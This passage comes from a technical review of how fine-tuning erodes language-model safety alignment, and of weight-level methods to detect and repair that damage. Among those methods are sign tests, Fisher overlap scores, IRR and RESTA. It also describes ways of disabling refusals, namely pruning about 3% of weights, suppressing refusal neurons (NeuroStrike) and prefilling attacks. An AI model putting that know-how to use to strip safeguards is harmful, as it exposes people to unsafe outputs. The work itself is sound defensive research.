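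The theorem about displacement holds for gradient flow over short times. If a little overlap remains at the start, its effect grows in proportion to t and can hide the t² term early on. Later, the neglected terms in t³ and higher dominate. The growth is therefore quadratic only in a window near the start of training, and the theorem doesn't cover a run of thousands of steps. The sensitive directions may also rotate as the weights change, in which case the result holds only if the coupling is stronger than the effect of the rotation.

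The two theorems as stated don't imply the quartic law, because the step from displacement to harm allows too large an error. The theory's lower bound on harm allows an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. In the ideal case where the first gradient lies entirely in directions with zero Fisher curvature, the cubic error disappears and harm starts at order t⁴, unless other fourth-order effects cancel it.

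The raw gradients at a given step may also not show whether the step helps or harms a target behaviour if the optimiser rescales each weight's step, as Adam does. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning can revive privacy leaks, bounds the change in a target loss by summing a contribution from each optimiser step. The first part of each contribution is the overlap between that step and the target's current gradient, and rescaling can reverse the sign of this overlap.

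### Experiments on overlap

The theory's developers tested the first part of the condition by computing Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers. They found a few large eigenvalues and a steep decline in every type of weight matrix. Some of this pattern is guaranteed, because a Fisher matrix averaged over 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the steep decline among those 100 is better evidence. Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the measured total for refusals, but 27% for science questions.

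The developers then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each run, where Δ is the total change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix. They first used a random projection to shrink both Δ and F. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
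|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad (harmful requests, compliant answers) | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

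After full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of Pure Bad, while the three benign datasets scored much lower. A developer could have computed these scores without testing the fine-tuned models on any harmful requests.

Alpaca Top 100 was an exception. It consists of harmless-looking examples that earlier researchers selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. Full fine-tuning on it made both models about as harmful as the bad advice did, but its overlap score did not clearly stand out from those of the benign datasets, so a developer relying on the score would have been falsely reassured. GSM8K was in the low-overlap group but still raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, so in that model the score separated types of data better than it tracked harm.

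Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The developers suggest this is because LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original model a poor guide. The LoRA results also count against their claim that degradation is unavoidable, since Llama was no more harmful after training on SamSum or GSM8K than before.

These experiments test whether overlap predicts harm, but not the quartic law, which would require measuring harm at many early points in training and fitting the exponent. The developers also did not measure the initial overlap or the coupling strength γ. They say the necessary curvature analysis would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but γ depends on the single product Hg, which one can estimate by computing the gradient at two nearby points.

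### Drift during training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured the accumulated delta at each step of fine-tuning against fixed danger and safety directions. They obtained the danger directions by fine-tuning the starting model on harmful examples, and the safety direction by giving it further safety training. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers. The delta moved steadily along the danger directions, while its component along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. A safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

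Any test that measured the delta along that safety direction would have missed the collapse. The safety vector in Wu and colleagues' sign test would probably have done better, because they compute it by subtracting a harmfully fine-tuned model from the aligned one, which makes it the reverse of a danger direction. Whether a test detects the damage can therefore depend on which reasonable definition of "safety vector" it uses.

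The timing fits the quartic law only in part. In Qwen3-8B, movement along the danger directions was fast at first and then slowed, whereas curvature coupling predicts a slow start followed by acceleration. This isn't a direct refutation, because the danger directions are not the same as the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix. The loss of safety did come late, with the score falling by only one point during the fast early drift before it collapsed.

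*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that updates start out orthogonal to safety-relevant directions. The study tracked changes in a model's internal activations, not its weights, along a direction that points back towards its behaviour before safety training. The cosine between the drift and this direction was already 0.43 after the first update and reached 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction cut harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, so the direction had a causal role.

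*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a safety basin, a region of weights within which a model stays safe, with a boundary so sharp that safety fails almost like a step function. The instability theory instead attributes the apparent suddenness to smooth quartic growth. It is hard to tell from attack success rates which account is right, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will switch abruptly from refusing to complying when the probabilities cross, even if they change smoothly.

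### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues reject conflicting examples as the main explanation of the collapse. Their low-conflict training data still caused severe damage, so they conclude that conflict is sufficient for collapse but not necessary. The instability theory offers one possible explanation, since a ranking made before fine-tuning can't reflect how gradients change direction later. Guo and colleagues argue for another, that safety training teaches a model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output while leaving the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact.

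Their main evidence comes from the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix, which they call sharpness. Safety training had reduced sharpness about 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the feed-forward layer's output. The corresponding rise for science questions was 1.2-fold. An importance score computed before fine-tuning could therefore greatly understate how sensitive refusals have become to changes in that down-projection.

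This rise in sharpness may be partly a result of the collapse. Guo and colleagues measure sharpness with the empirical Fisher, using a fixed refusal as the target answer. When a model is almost certain to give that refusal, its gradient is close to zero. When fine-tuning makes the refusal less likely, the gradient tends to grow, and so does the measured sharpness. That could explain a general increase, but not why sharpness fell in the middle layers.

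They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one at the first word of the answer, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the last layer's output feeds almost directly into the word probabilities, so replacing it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. A simpler experiment better supports the routing account by showing that damaged models could still refuse but no longer reliably started to. Beginning the answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one damaged model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

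Limiting sharpness reduced attack success, but the rate still rose with more fine-tuning examples. In the Llama model with the most safety training, attack success under LoRA was 11.0% after 100 examples and 31.2% after 5,000. Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization, which steers training towards flat regions, gave 42.1% and 49.4% at those sizes, compared with 59.6% and 67.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

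### Curvature-aware restoration

Curvature can also guide a repair after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, start from the finished model and use two sets of examples: harmful content to suppress and ordinary task data to preserve. Their basic update is

change in weights = H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on harmful content

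where H is now the curvature of the loss on the task data. The gradient points towards making harmful answers less likely. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the change large where the task loss is flat and small where it is steeply curved. The calculation takes account of interactions between weights, which a test of one weight at a time ignores. The full matrix is too large to invert, so the method approximates its inverse and changes only the LoRA parameters.

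In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on Dolly raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair reduced it to 3.0%. Fine-tuning had lowered the loss on Dolly from 1.9 to 1.2, and the repair raised it to 1.3, undoing roughly a seventh of the improvement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repair reduced the share of harmful responses from 24.7% to 1.5% and undid about a twelfth of the improvement.

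The repair was much less effective against prefilling, an attack that forces the answer to begin with a few non-refusing words. The attack succeeded 47.4% of the time against the original Llama model, 78.4% before the repair, and 63.0% after it. Passing a test on plain requests was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave once it had begun to comply.

Bach and colleagues interpret their results as showing that fine-tuning largely preserves the loss landscape for harmful content, which seems to conflict with the instability theory. They measured the loss on each harmful example before and after fine-tuning and found correlations of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of data. A high correlation shows that the examples kept their relative difficulty, but it ignores any shift that affects them all equally. If fine-tuning made all harmful answers easier to produce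 by the same amount, the correlation would be 1. In the LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.995 even though fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals and made harmful responses 18 times as common.

### Testing the start and testing the end

A sign test or an angle measured at the start of training can't show that the finished model is safe. In the two-weight example, the first gradient doesn't change the safety weight, but the harm still reaches 0.66. The same problem arises even if the quartic law isn't exactly right, because any change in the gradient's direction during training is enough to cause it.

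Constraining every training step is a stronger safeguard than checking only the first. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a projection once and applies it to every update, so the total weight change can't enter the excluded directions even if the gradient changes direction. The remaining risk is that the sensitive directions themselves change, so *SafeAnchor* (2026) recomputes them after each round of fine-tuning.

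The objection about timing does not apply to a test on the finished delta, because the delta is the sum of all the training steps and the model's behaviour depends only on its final weights. But the delta is hard to interpret. The overlap score tested the finished delta and included curvature, yet it missed Alpaca Top 100 and failed under LoRA. A sign test uses less information than the overlap score. In the two-weight example, training raises b, so a safety vector with a positive entry for b would agree with the update in sign while the harm grew. Size alone is no better. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* finds that models can move equally far from their starting weights and differ greatly in how well they keep their broader abilities.

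Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show that testing a model's outputs before an update can't certify the model that the update will produce. They conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update. But calculating the harm exactly from the weights requires running the model on safety prompts at many points between the old weights and the new ones. One of those points is the finished model, and the developer could simply measure its refusals instead.

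## Interpretability evidence on where behaviours sit in the weights

A rule that deletes individual weight changes assumes that each weight belongs mainly to one behaviour. If the same weight serves both refusals and mathematics, neither keeping nor deleting its change can be right for both. Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks compute their answers, has found evidence for and against this assumption. Researchers have disabled refusals by removing a small fraction of a model's weights, and recent studies find that neurons have clearer roles than most of the field believed. Other studies find mechanisms that extend across whole weight matrices. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron with one clear role still has thousands of weights, most of which may have no clear role of their own.

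### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a request is harmful. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. Spacing the features evenly, 120 degrees apart, gives these values when one feature is present:

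| | Harmful request | Word problem | Request for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

Neurons in many current models can take negative values. A unit in the next layer reads both neurons, multiplying each by a weight. Raising its first weight by 0.2 raises its response to harmful requests by 0.2 and lowers its response to word problems and to code by 0.1 each. Because that one weight affects all three features, and in opposite directions, it makes little sense to call it a safety weight or a mathematics weight.

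The unit can still respond to only one feature. With weights of −0.5 and +0.87, it gives +1 for word problems and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and a threshold at zero then removes the negative responses. But the response to word problems weakens when another feature is also present, so a harmful request phrased as a word problem gives only 0.5.

Suppose safety training changes the unit's weights by (1, 0), so that it responds to harmful requests, and mathematics training then changes them by (−0.5, +0.87). The second change lowers the response to harmful requests by 0.5, which is a real conflict. A sign test flags the first weight. Deleting the −0.5 removes the conflict, but mathematics training then raises the response to word problems by 0.75 instead of 1. The deletion also lowers the unit's response to code by a further 0.25, although neither training run was about code.

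Repairing the same conflict can remove much more of the gain on word problems if the features are arranged differently. If harmful requests take the second column of the table and word problems the third, the safety vector becomes (−0.5, +0.87) and the mathematics delta becomes (−0.5, −0.87). The conflict is again 0.5, but the test now flags the second weight, and deleting that entry from the mathematics delta cuts the gain in the response to word problems from 1 to 0.25.

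### Mechanisms as vectors across many weights

If mechanisms share weights, one alternative is to divide each weight's value among them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is simple, meaning that it uses few directions and few layers. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers and still be a single component. Removing that component should leave the output unchanged on inputs that don't use the fact.

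Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if the component for the current input stayed, but removing that component caused a large error. Some components also carried part of a second function. In another network, which split the 50 neurons between two layers, single components spanned both layers.

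These networks had more functions than neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The experiments therefore show that the method can find shared mechanisms, but not that language models have them. Applying the method to language models was computationally demanding because every component was as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by using smaller subcomponents that researchers can later combine.

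In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the matrices of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into rank-one pieces, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Their training also required the model to keep working when an adversary chose which supposedly unneeded pieces to remove. About 10,000 pieces across 24 matrices were in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. One piece responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words such as "there" in "there is".

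A rank-one piece can contribute to every weight in its matrix. Each matrix had roughly 415 active pieces on average, so a stored weight is the sum of up to several hundred contributions, some positive and some negative. A sign test uses only the sign of that sum. Most of the attention pieces also extended across several heads, the parts of an attention layer that draw information from earlier words in parallel. Removing one of these pieces sharply reduced attention to recent words.

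Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some of the pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming signal was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

The decomposition is far from exact. When the model used only the pieces judged necessary, it predicted text about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through training. An adversary given 160 optimisation steps could ruin the output by removing supposedly irrelevant pieces. The model is also too small to have refusals to study, so the evidence concerns behaviours like grammar and punctuation.

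In an editing experiment from the same study, Bushnaq and colleagues changed one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The piece belonged to a 768 × 3,072 matrix, so even this trivial change in behaviour could alter any of 2.4 million weights. The edit worked, but a LoRA trained on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. A LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on neighbouring text, but not on text elsewhere. The researchers chose emoticons because few pieces seemed to deal with them, so an edit to refusals would probably be harder.

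### Removing and freezing safety weights

The best-known evidence that safety occupies particular weights comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They scored every weight in the linear layers of Llama-2-7B-chat by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the model's loss would change if that weight were zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that scored high only on refusals.

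Removing less than 3% of the weights raised attack success from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six standard benchmarks stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. With adversarial prompts, removing less than 1% was enough, and accuracy stayed above 0.53.

The separation depended on exempting useful weights. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for safety without exempting any, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six benchmarks offer two possible answers and the others mostly four. The weights that mattered most for refusing were therefore also ones the model needed for nearly everything else, and the isolated 3% is what remains after setting those shared weights aside. Even the separation achieved with the exemption is less clean than the raw accuracies suggest, because a model that falls from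 0.58 to 0.50 has lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

The overlap was larger in attention layers than in feed-forward layers. If changes to weights follow the same pattern as the weights themselves, weight-by-weight repair should do more harm to the behaviours to keep when applied to attention layers.

Wei and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they froze the weights most important for safety, fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples and measured attack success. If refusals depend on a small set of weights, freezing those weights should protect the refusals.

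| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples, but freezing nearly half of the weights made no difference against fine-tuning on 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

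This result is a serious problem for any test that checks only safety-critical weights. The delta on a frozen weight is exactly zero, so it can't oppose a safety vector or be large. The model would have perfectly passed a sign or magnitude test restricted to the top 48% of weights, even though 94% of attacks succeeded. A test that covers every weight but ranks the changes by the weights' original importance for refusals could also miss the damage, which came through weights in the lower-scoring half. The two experiments can both be right, because removing a weight tests whether the existing mechanism needs it, while freezing it tests whether training has to change it to defeat the mechanism.

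### Concentrated safety neurons

More recent work on localisation mostly concerns neurons in the usual sense, units that each produce one number for an input. NeuroStrike, a 2026 attack, locates neurons responsible for refusals and suppresses them while the model runs. The model then gives unsafe answers without any specially written prompt.

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) treat this concentration as a defect that training can correct. At each layer they train a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and select the neurons to which it gives its largest weights. They switch these neurons off and train the model to refuse without them, which forces other neurons to take over. Then they repeat the search and switch off the new set. Across three language models and six kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, and the models kept their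 accuracy on the task they were learning.

If that is right, concentration depends on how a developer trained the model, and a map of its safety neurons can go out of date. Gao and colleagues therefore update their map periodically during fine-tuning.

Using a classifier to find the neurons is open to doubt, however, because it shows where information about a request's harmfulness can be read from the model, and the model may not use that information there to refuse. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads disabled safety less effectively, for the same loss of ability, than removing the weights the team had isolated by score. NeuronGuard can tolerate an imperfect selection because it trains the model to cope with losing whichever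 neurons it selects, but a repair that deletes weights has to select exactly the right ones.

Gao and colleagues also report that the gradients for safety and for an unrelated task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, pointed in opposing directions in a large fraction of training steps. Two unrelated gradients would oppose each other about half the time, so this frequency alone is weak evidence that the task threatened safety.

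### Clean neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenges the idea that superposition makes neurons unreadable. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on how one counts weak activations and what qualifies as one job.

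Cammarata also disputes some of the early evidence for superposition. In the image model that supplied much of it, almost no neuron in the last layer had seemed interpretable. Changing the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99–100% of them easy to interpret. On this account, a network with too few neurons uses each one for a broader concept, such as all cars, rather than for several unrelated things. If so, the three-feature example exaggerates how arbitrarily neurons are shared. But a broad neuron can also mix a behaviour to keep with one to remove. For example, a neuron that handled all step-by-step instructions would be used for both recipes and bomb-making.

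Other studies support parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that learns a separate dictionary of features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some had several major roles.

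*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the sparsity measurement to 23 open models. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply did not test the claim that most neurons have one main job, but its results mean that even if every neuron had only one job, a behaviour in a large model could involve a great many neurons.

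### From neurons to single weights

Even if a neuron had one clear role, that would not justify sorting its weights one at a time. Each feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, with two sets of 4,096 that read from the residual stream and one set of 4,096 that writes back to it. The neuron's role depends on the sums over those sets. The freedom to rotate the stream's coordinates suggests that individual coordinates need not mean anything.

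The unit that responds only to word problems in the earlier example shows how this works on the reading side. Its first weight, −0.5, both contributes a quarter of the response to word problems and stops the unit from responding to harmful requests. Raising that weight to +0.7 would make the unit respond more strongly to harmful requests (0.7) than to word problems (0.4).

A neuron writes to the residual stream by adding its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. Raising one entry of that vector pushes the corresponding coordinate up when the activation is positive and down when it is negative. So if a neuron has two clean poles with different functions, a single weight change affects those functions in opposite directions. Cammarata counts each of those poles as clean in the 90% figure.

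*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One of the study's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John". It activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Although the neuron outputs a single concept, editing it to remove knowledge of hacking tools could damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

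Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact can be read from the model even though it isn't in one place.

These findings suggest that neurons are a better unit than single weights for comparing two models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A harmful change may therefore involve neurons that also have legitimate uses, and deleting the change can affect those uses too.

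### Random dropping and one-bit deltas

Research on compressing deltas tests how much individual entries matter. Compression lets a company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one base model store each delta in less space. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, a method that randomly drops each delta entry with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, each ten times as large. Models fine-tuned for chat, mathematics or code kept most of their abilities after losing 90% of their delta entries, and in some cases 99%.

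DARE can work because, in a linear unit, rescaling the remaining entries keeps the delta's average effect on the output unchanged, and the random errors partly cancel. If 4,096 inputs make equal contributions in the same direction, dropping 90% of the entries causes a typical error of about 5% of the delta's total effect. If the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, the typical error is about three times that effect. DARE therefore works best when a behaviour is spread over many weights whose small changes push the output in the same direction.

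DARE also suggests that large entries aren't always essential. A random 10% of a task vector's entries can be enough after rescaling, even though the trimming step in TIES would have discarded most of them. Yadav and colleagues lost little performance when they kept only the largest 20% of each task vector, but this doesn't show that the behaviour is only in those entries.

Random deletion without rescaling is more relevant to a safety repair. On average, deleting a random half of a delta's entries has the same effect on a linear unit as halving the whole delta. Multiplying the mathematics delta by 0.5 is therefore an even simpler baseline than random deletion for a sign test that deletes about half of the entries.

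BitDelta (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compresses the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It keeps the sign of each change but replaces the individual sizes in each matrix with a single number. That number starts as the average absolute size of the changes, and a short round of training then adjusts it to match the fine-tuned model's outputs. In models of up to 70 billion parameters, the method cut the memory needed per fine-tuned model more than tenfold with little loss of performance. If the changes have a Gaussian distribution, the compressed version has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original.

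This is good evidence that signs carry information about a behaviour, and a reason to doubt plain magnitude tests. After compression, every entry in a matrix's delta has the same magnitude, so a magnitude test cannot rank them, yet the model behaves much as before. But BitDelta uses millions of signs together to reproduce one behaviour, so it doesn't show that two behaviours conflict at a weight where their deltas have opposite signs. For two one-bit deltas to the same matrix, the share of opposite signs determines the cosine, which is 0 when the share is 50% and 0.5 when it is 25%. As the theory of linear units showed, the cosine does not determine whether two changes conflict when inputs are correlated.

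Both methods have limits. DARE depends on the weight changes being small. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning typically changed each weight by at most 0.002, but continued pretraining produced changes of around 0.03, and dropping some of these larger changes damaged the model. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) traces failures at high dropping rates to the very large rescaling factor and to deltas with a large mean or variance. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) found that one-bit compression can significantly harm models specialised in tasks such as mathematics. It does better by storing a delta's strongest singular directions, each of which combines many weights, more precisely than its weaker ones. *ImPart* (2025) also improves on entry-by-entry compression, by dropping fewer entries from the more important directions.

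## Experiments that delete the parameters a sign test flags

DARE and BitDelta each compress a single delta, so they can't show whether two behaviours conflict at the weights where their deltas have opposite signs. Testing this requires resetting those weights and measuring how the model then behaves. Wu and colleagues ran the main experiments of this kind on Llama-2-7B-chat, using their repair method IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate).

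### The IRR procedure

IRR starts from an aligned model and a version of it that somebody has fine-tuned for a task.

1. Build the safety vector. Fine-tune the aligned model on 1,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtract the resulting weights from the aligned ones.
2. Flag. Multiply the fine-tuning delta by the safety vector, weight by weight, and flag every weight where the product is zero or negative.
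3. Rank. Put the flagged weights in order of their Fisher importance for refusals.
4. Reset. Set the delta to zero for the top share of the ranking, which returns those weights to their values in the aligned model.
5. Recalibrate. Adjust the remaining entries of the delta to make up for lost task performance.

Here are the flagging, ranking and resetting steps on five invented weights, with a reset of the top two.

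| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mathematics delta | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Product | −0.12 | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Flagged | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Importance for refusals | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rank | 1 | | 3 | 2 | |
| Delta after the reset | 0 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.5 |

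Weight 3 changes the most, but its change is kept because the weight matters least for refusals. Weight 2 matters most for refusals and also changes a lot, but its change is kept because it has the same sign as the safety vector.

IRR is right not to reset weight 2 if refusals still had room to improve before the mathematics training, because the change to that weight may have helped them. If refusals were already near their optimum, the sign is uninformative, and the damage is proportional to the sum of each weight's importance times its squared change. By that measure, weight 2 causes 59% of the damage and the two resets repair only 17%.

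The rule also flags products of exactly zero. If the delta's entry is zero, there is nothing to reset. But if the safety vector's entry is zero, the rule flags a change that doesn't oppose the safety vector. This can happen when a short training run leaves some weights unchanged, for instance because 16-bit arithmetic rounds away a tiny update.

The recalibration step uses an inverse-Hessian correction, which has the same form as the one in Optimal Brain Surgeon, a classic method for removing weights from a network. After resetting entry m of a delta u, it changes the other entries by

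−(uₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) × column m of H⁻¹

where H is the matrix of curvatures. Suppose that H comes from word problems, that weights 1 and 2 each have a curvature of 1, and that the entry for the pair is 0.5. Resetting the −0.3 at weight 1 then moves weight 2's entry from −0.6 to −0.75, so that weight 2 takes over part of the lost mathematical function.

Weight 2 is the most important of the five for refusals, and enlarging its change adds about twice as much damage, by the same measure, as the two resets removed. The numbers are invented, but the correction can counteract the repair whenever it protects mathematics without taking refusals into account.

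### Results after mathematics training

After training on mathematics, Wu and colleagues' model had a safety score of 80.12 out of 100 on plainly worded harmful questions. IRR raised it to 99.56. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.06% to 42.91%, or about two of the 1,319 test problems.

The loss is also small compared with the gain from fine-tuning. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-chat scored 22.74% on GSM8K before any mathematics training. If that figure holds for Wu and colleagues' set-up, IRR removed less than 1% of the gain.

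The repair was weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. It raised the safety score on these from 35.25 to 79.65, compared with a final score of 99.56 on plain questions. A developer who tested only plain questions would have thought the repair almost complete.

Safe LoRA, which projects a fine-tuning update onto directions associated with safety, preserved much less of the model's mathematical ability. The resulting model scored 22.61% on GSM8K, almost exactly what Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for the model with no mathematics training, so Safe LoRA seems to have erased nearly everything the model had learned from that training.

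A comparison on Chinese data is unreliable because Wu and colleagues report identical Safe LoRA results after Chinese training and after mathematics training in every column, including the task score of 22.61. Two different models are unlikely to match on every measure, so one row is probably a copying error. The mathematics row seems to be the correct one, because 22.61 is close to the untrained model's GSM8K accuracy.

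Developers using IRR must also choose what share of entries to remove, because the sign test doesn't determine it. Wu and colleagues set the share at 60%, 10% or 80%, depending on the experiment. A developer has to find a good share by measuring the repaired model's safety and accuracy, or reuse one from an experiment whose model may not resemble their own.

### Adding the safety vector without a sign test

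Much of IRR's success may come from having a good safety vector. RESTA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced, adds a similar vector, scaled by one half, to all the fine-tuned model's weights, with no sign test, importance score or correction.

On the five invented weights, RESTA changes the mathematics delta from (−0.3, −0.6, −0.9, +0.2, +0.5) to (−0.1, −0.7, −0.85, −0.05, +0.65). Entries that oppose the safety vector shrink or change sign, while entries that agree with it grow. RESTA therefore enlarges the change at weight 2, which IRR leaves as it is.

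Bhardwaj and colleagues built their vector from only 100 harmful questions, taken from their own benchmark. Results on that benchmark therefore partly reflect questions that helped to make the vector. HarmfulQA, a set of 196 questions from other sources, is a fairer test. In these experiments, GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe.

| Mathematics model | Unsafe answers before RESTA | Unsafe answers after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
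|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 16.5% | 2.1% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.6% | 1.0% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

RESTA cut unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models, averaged over five training datasets and three outside benchmarks. The 5.1% comes from a version that also randomly drops 30% of the delta's entries before adding the vector. RESTA repaired plain refusals without sorting the weight changes. Its training recipes and tests differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so these figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but they are a demanding baseline for the sign test.

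Later tests of RESTA on other models found much smaller gains. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared repair methods on a medical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations. This training had cut refusals of harmful requests in HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. RESTA raised them only to 60.0%, and it lowered refusals on a second set, AdvBench, from 81.5% to 76.5%. It also lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 50.6% to 46.5%. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applied RESTA to eight publicly released fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B. The average safety score rose from 50.9 to 56.7, while a score for general ability fell from 7.3 to 6.8.

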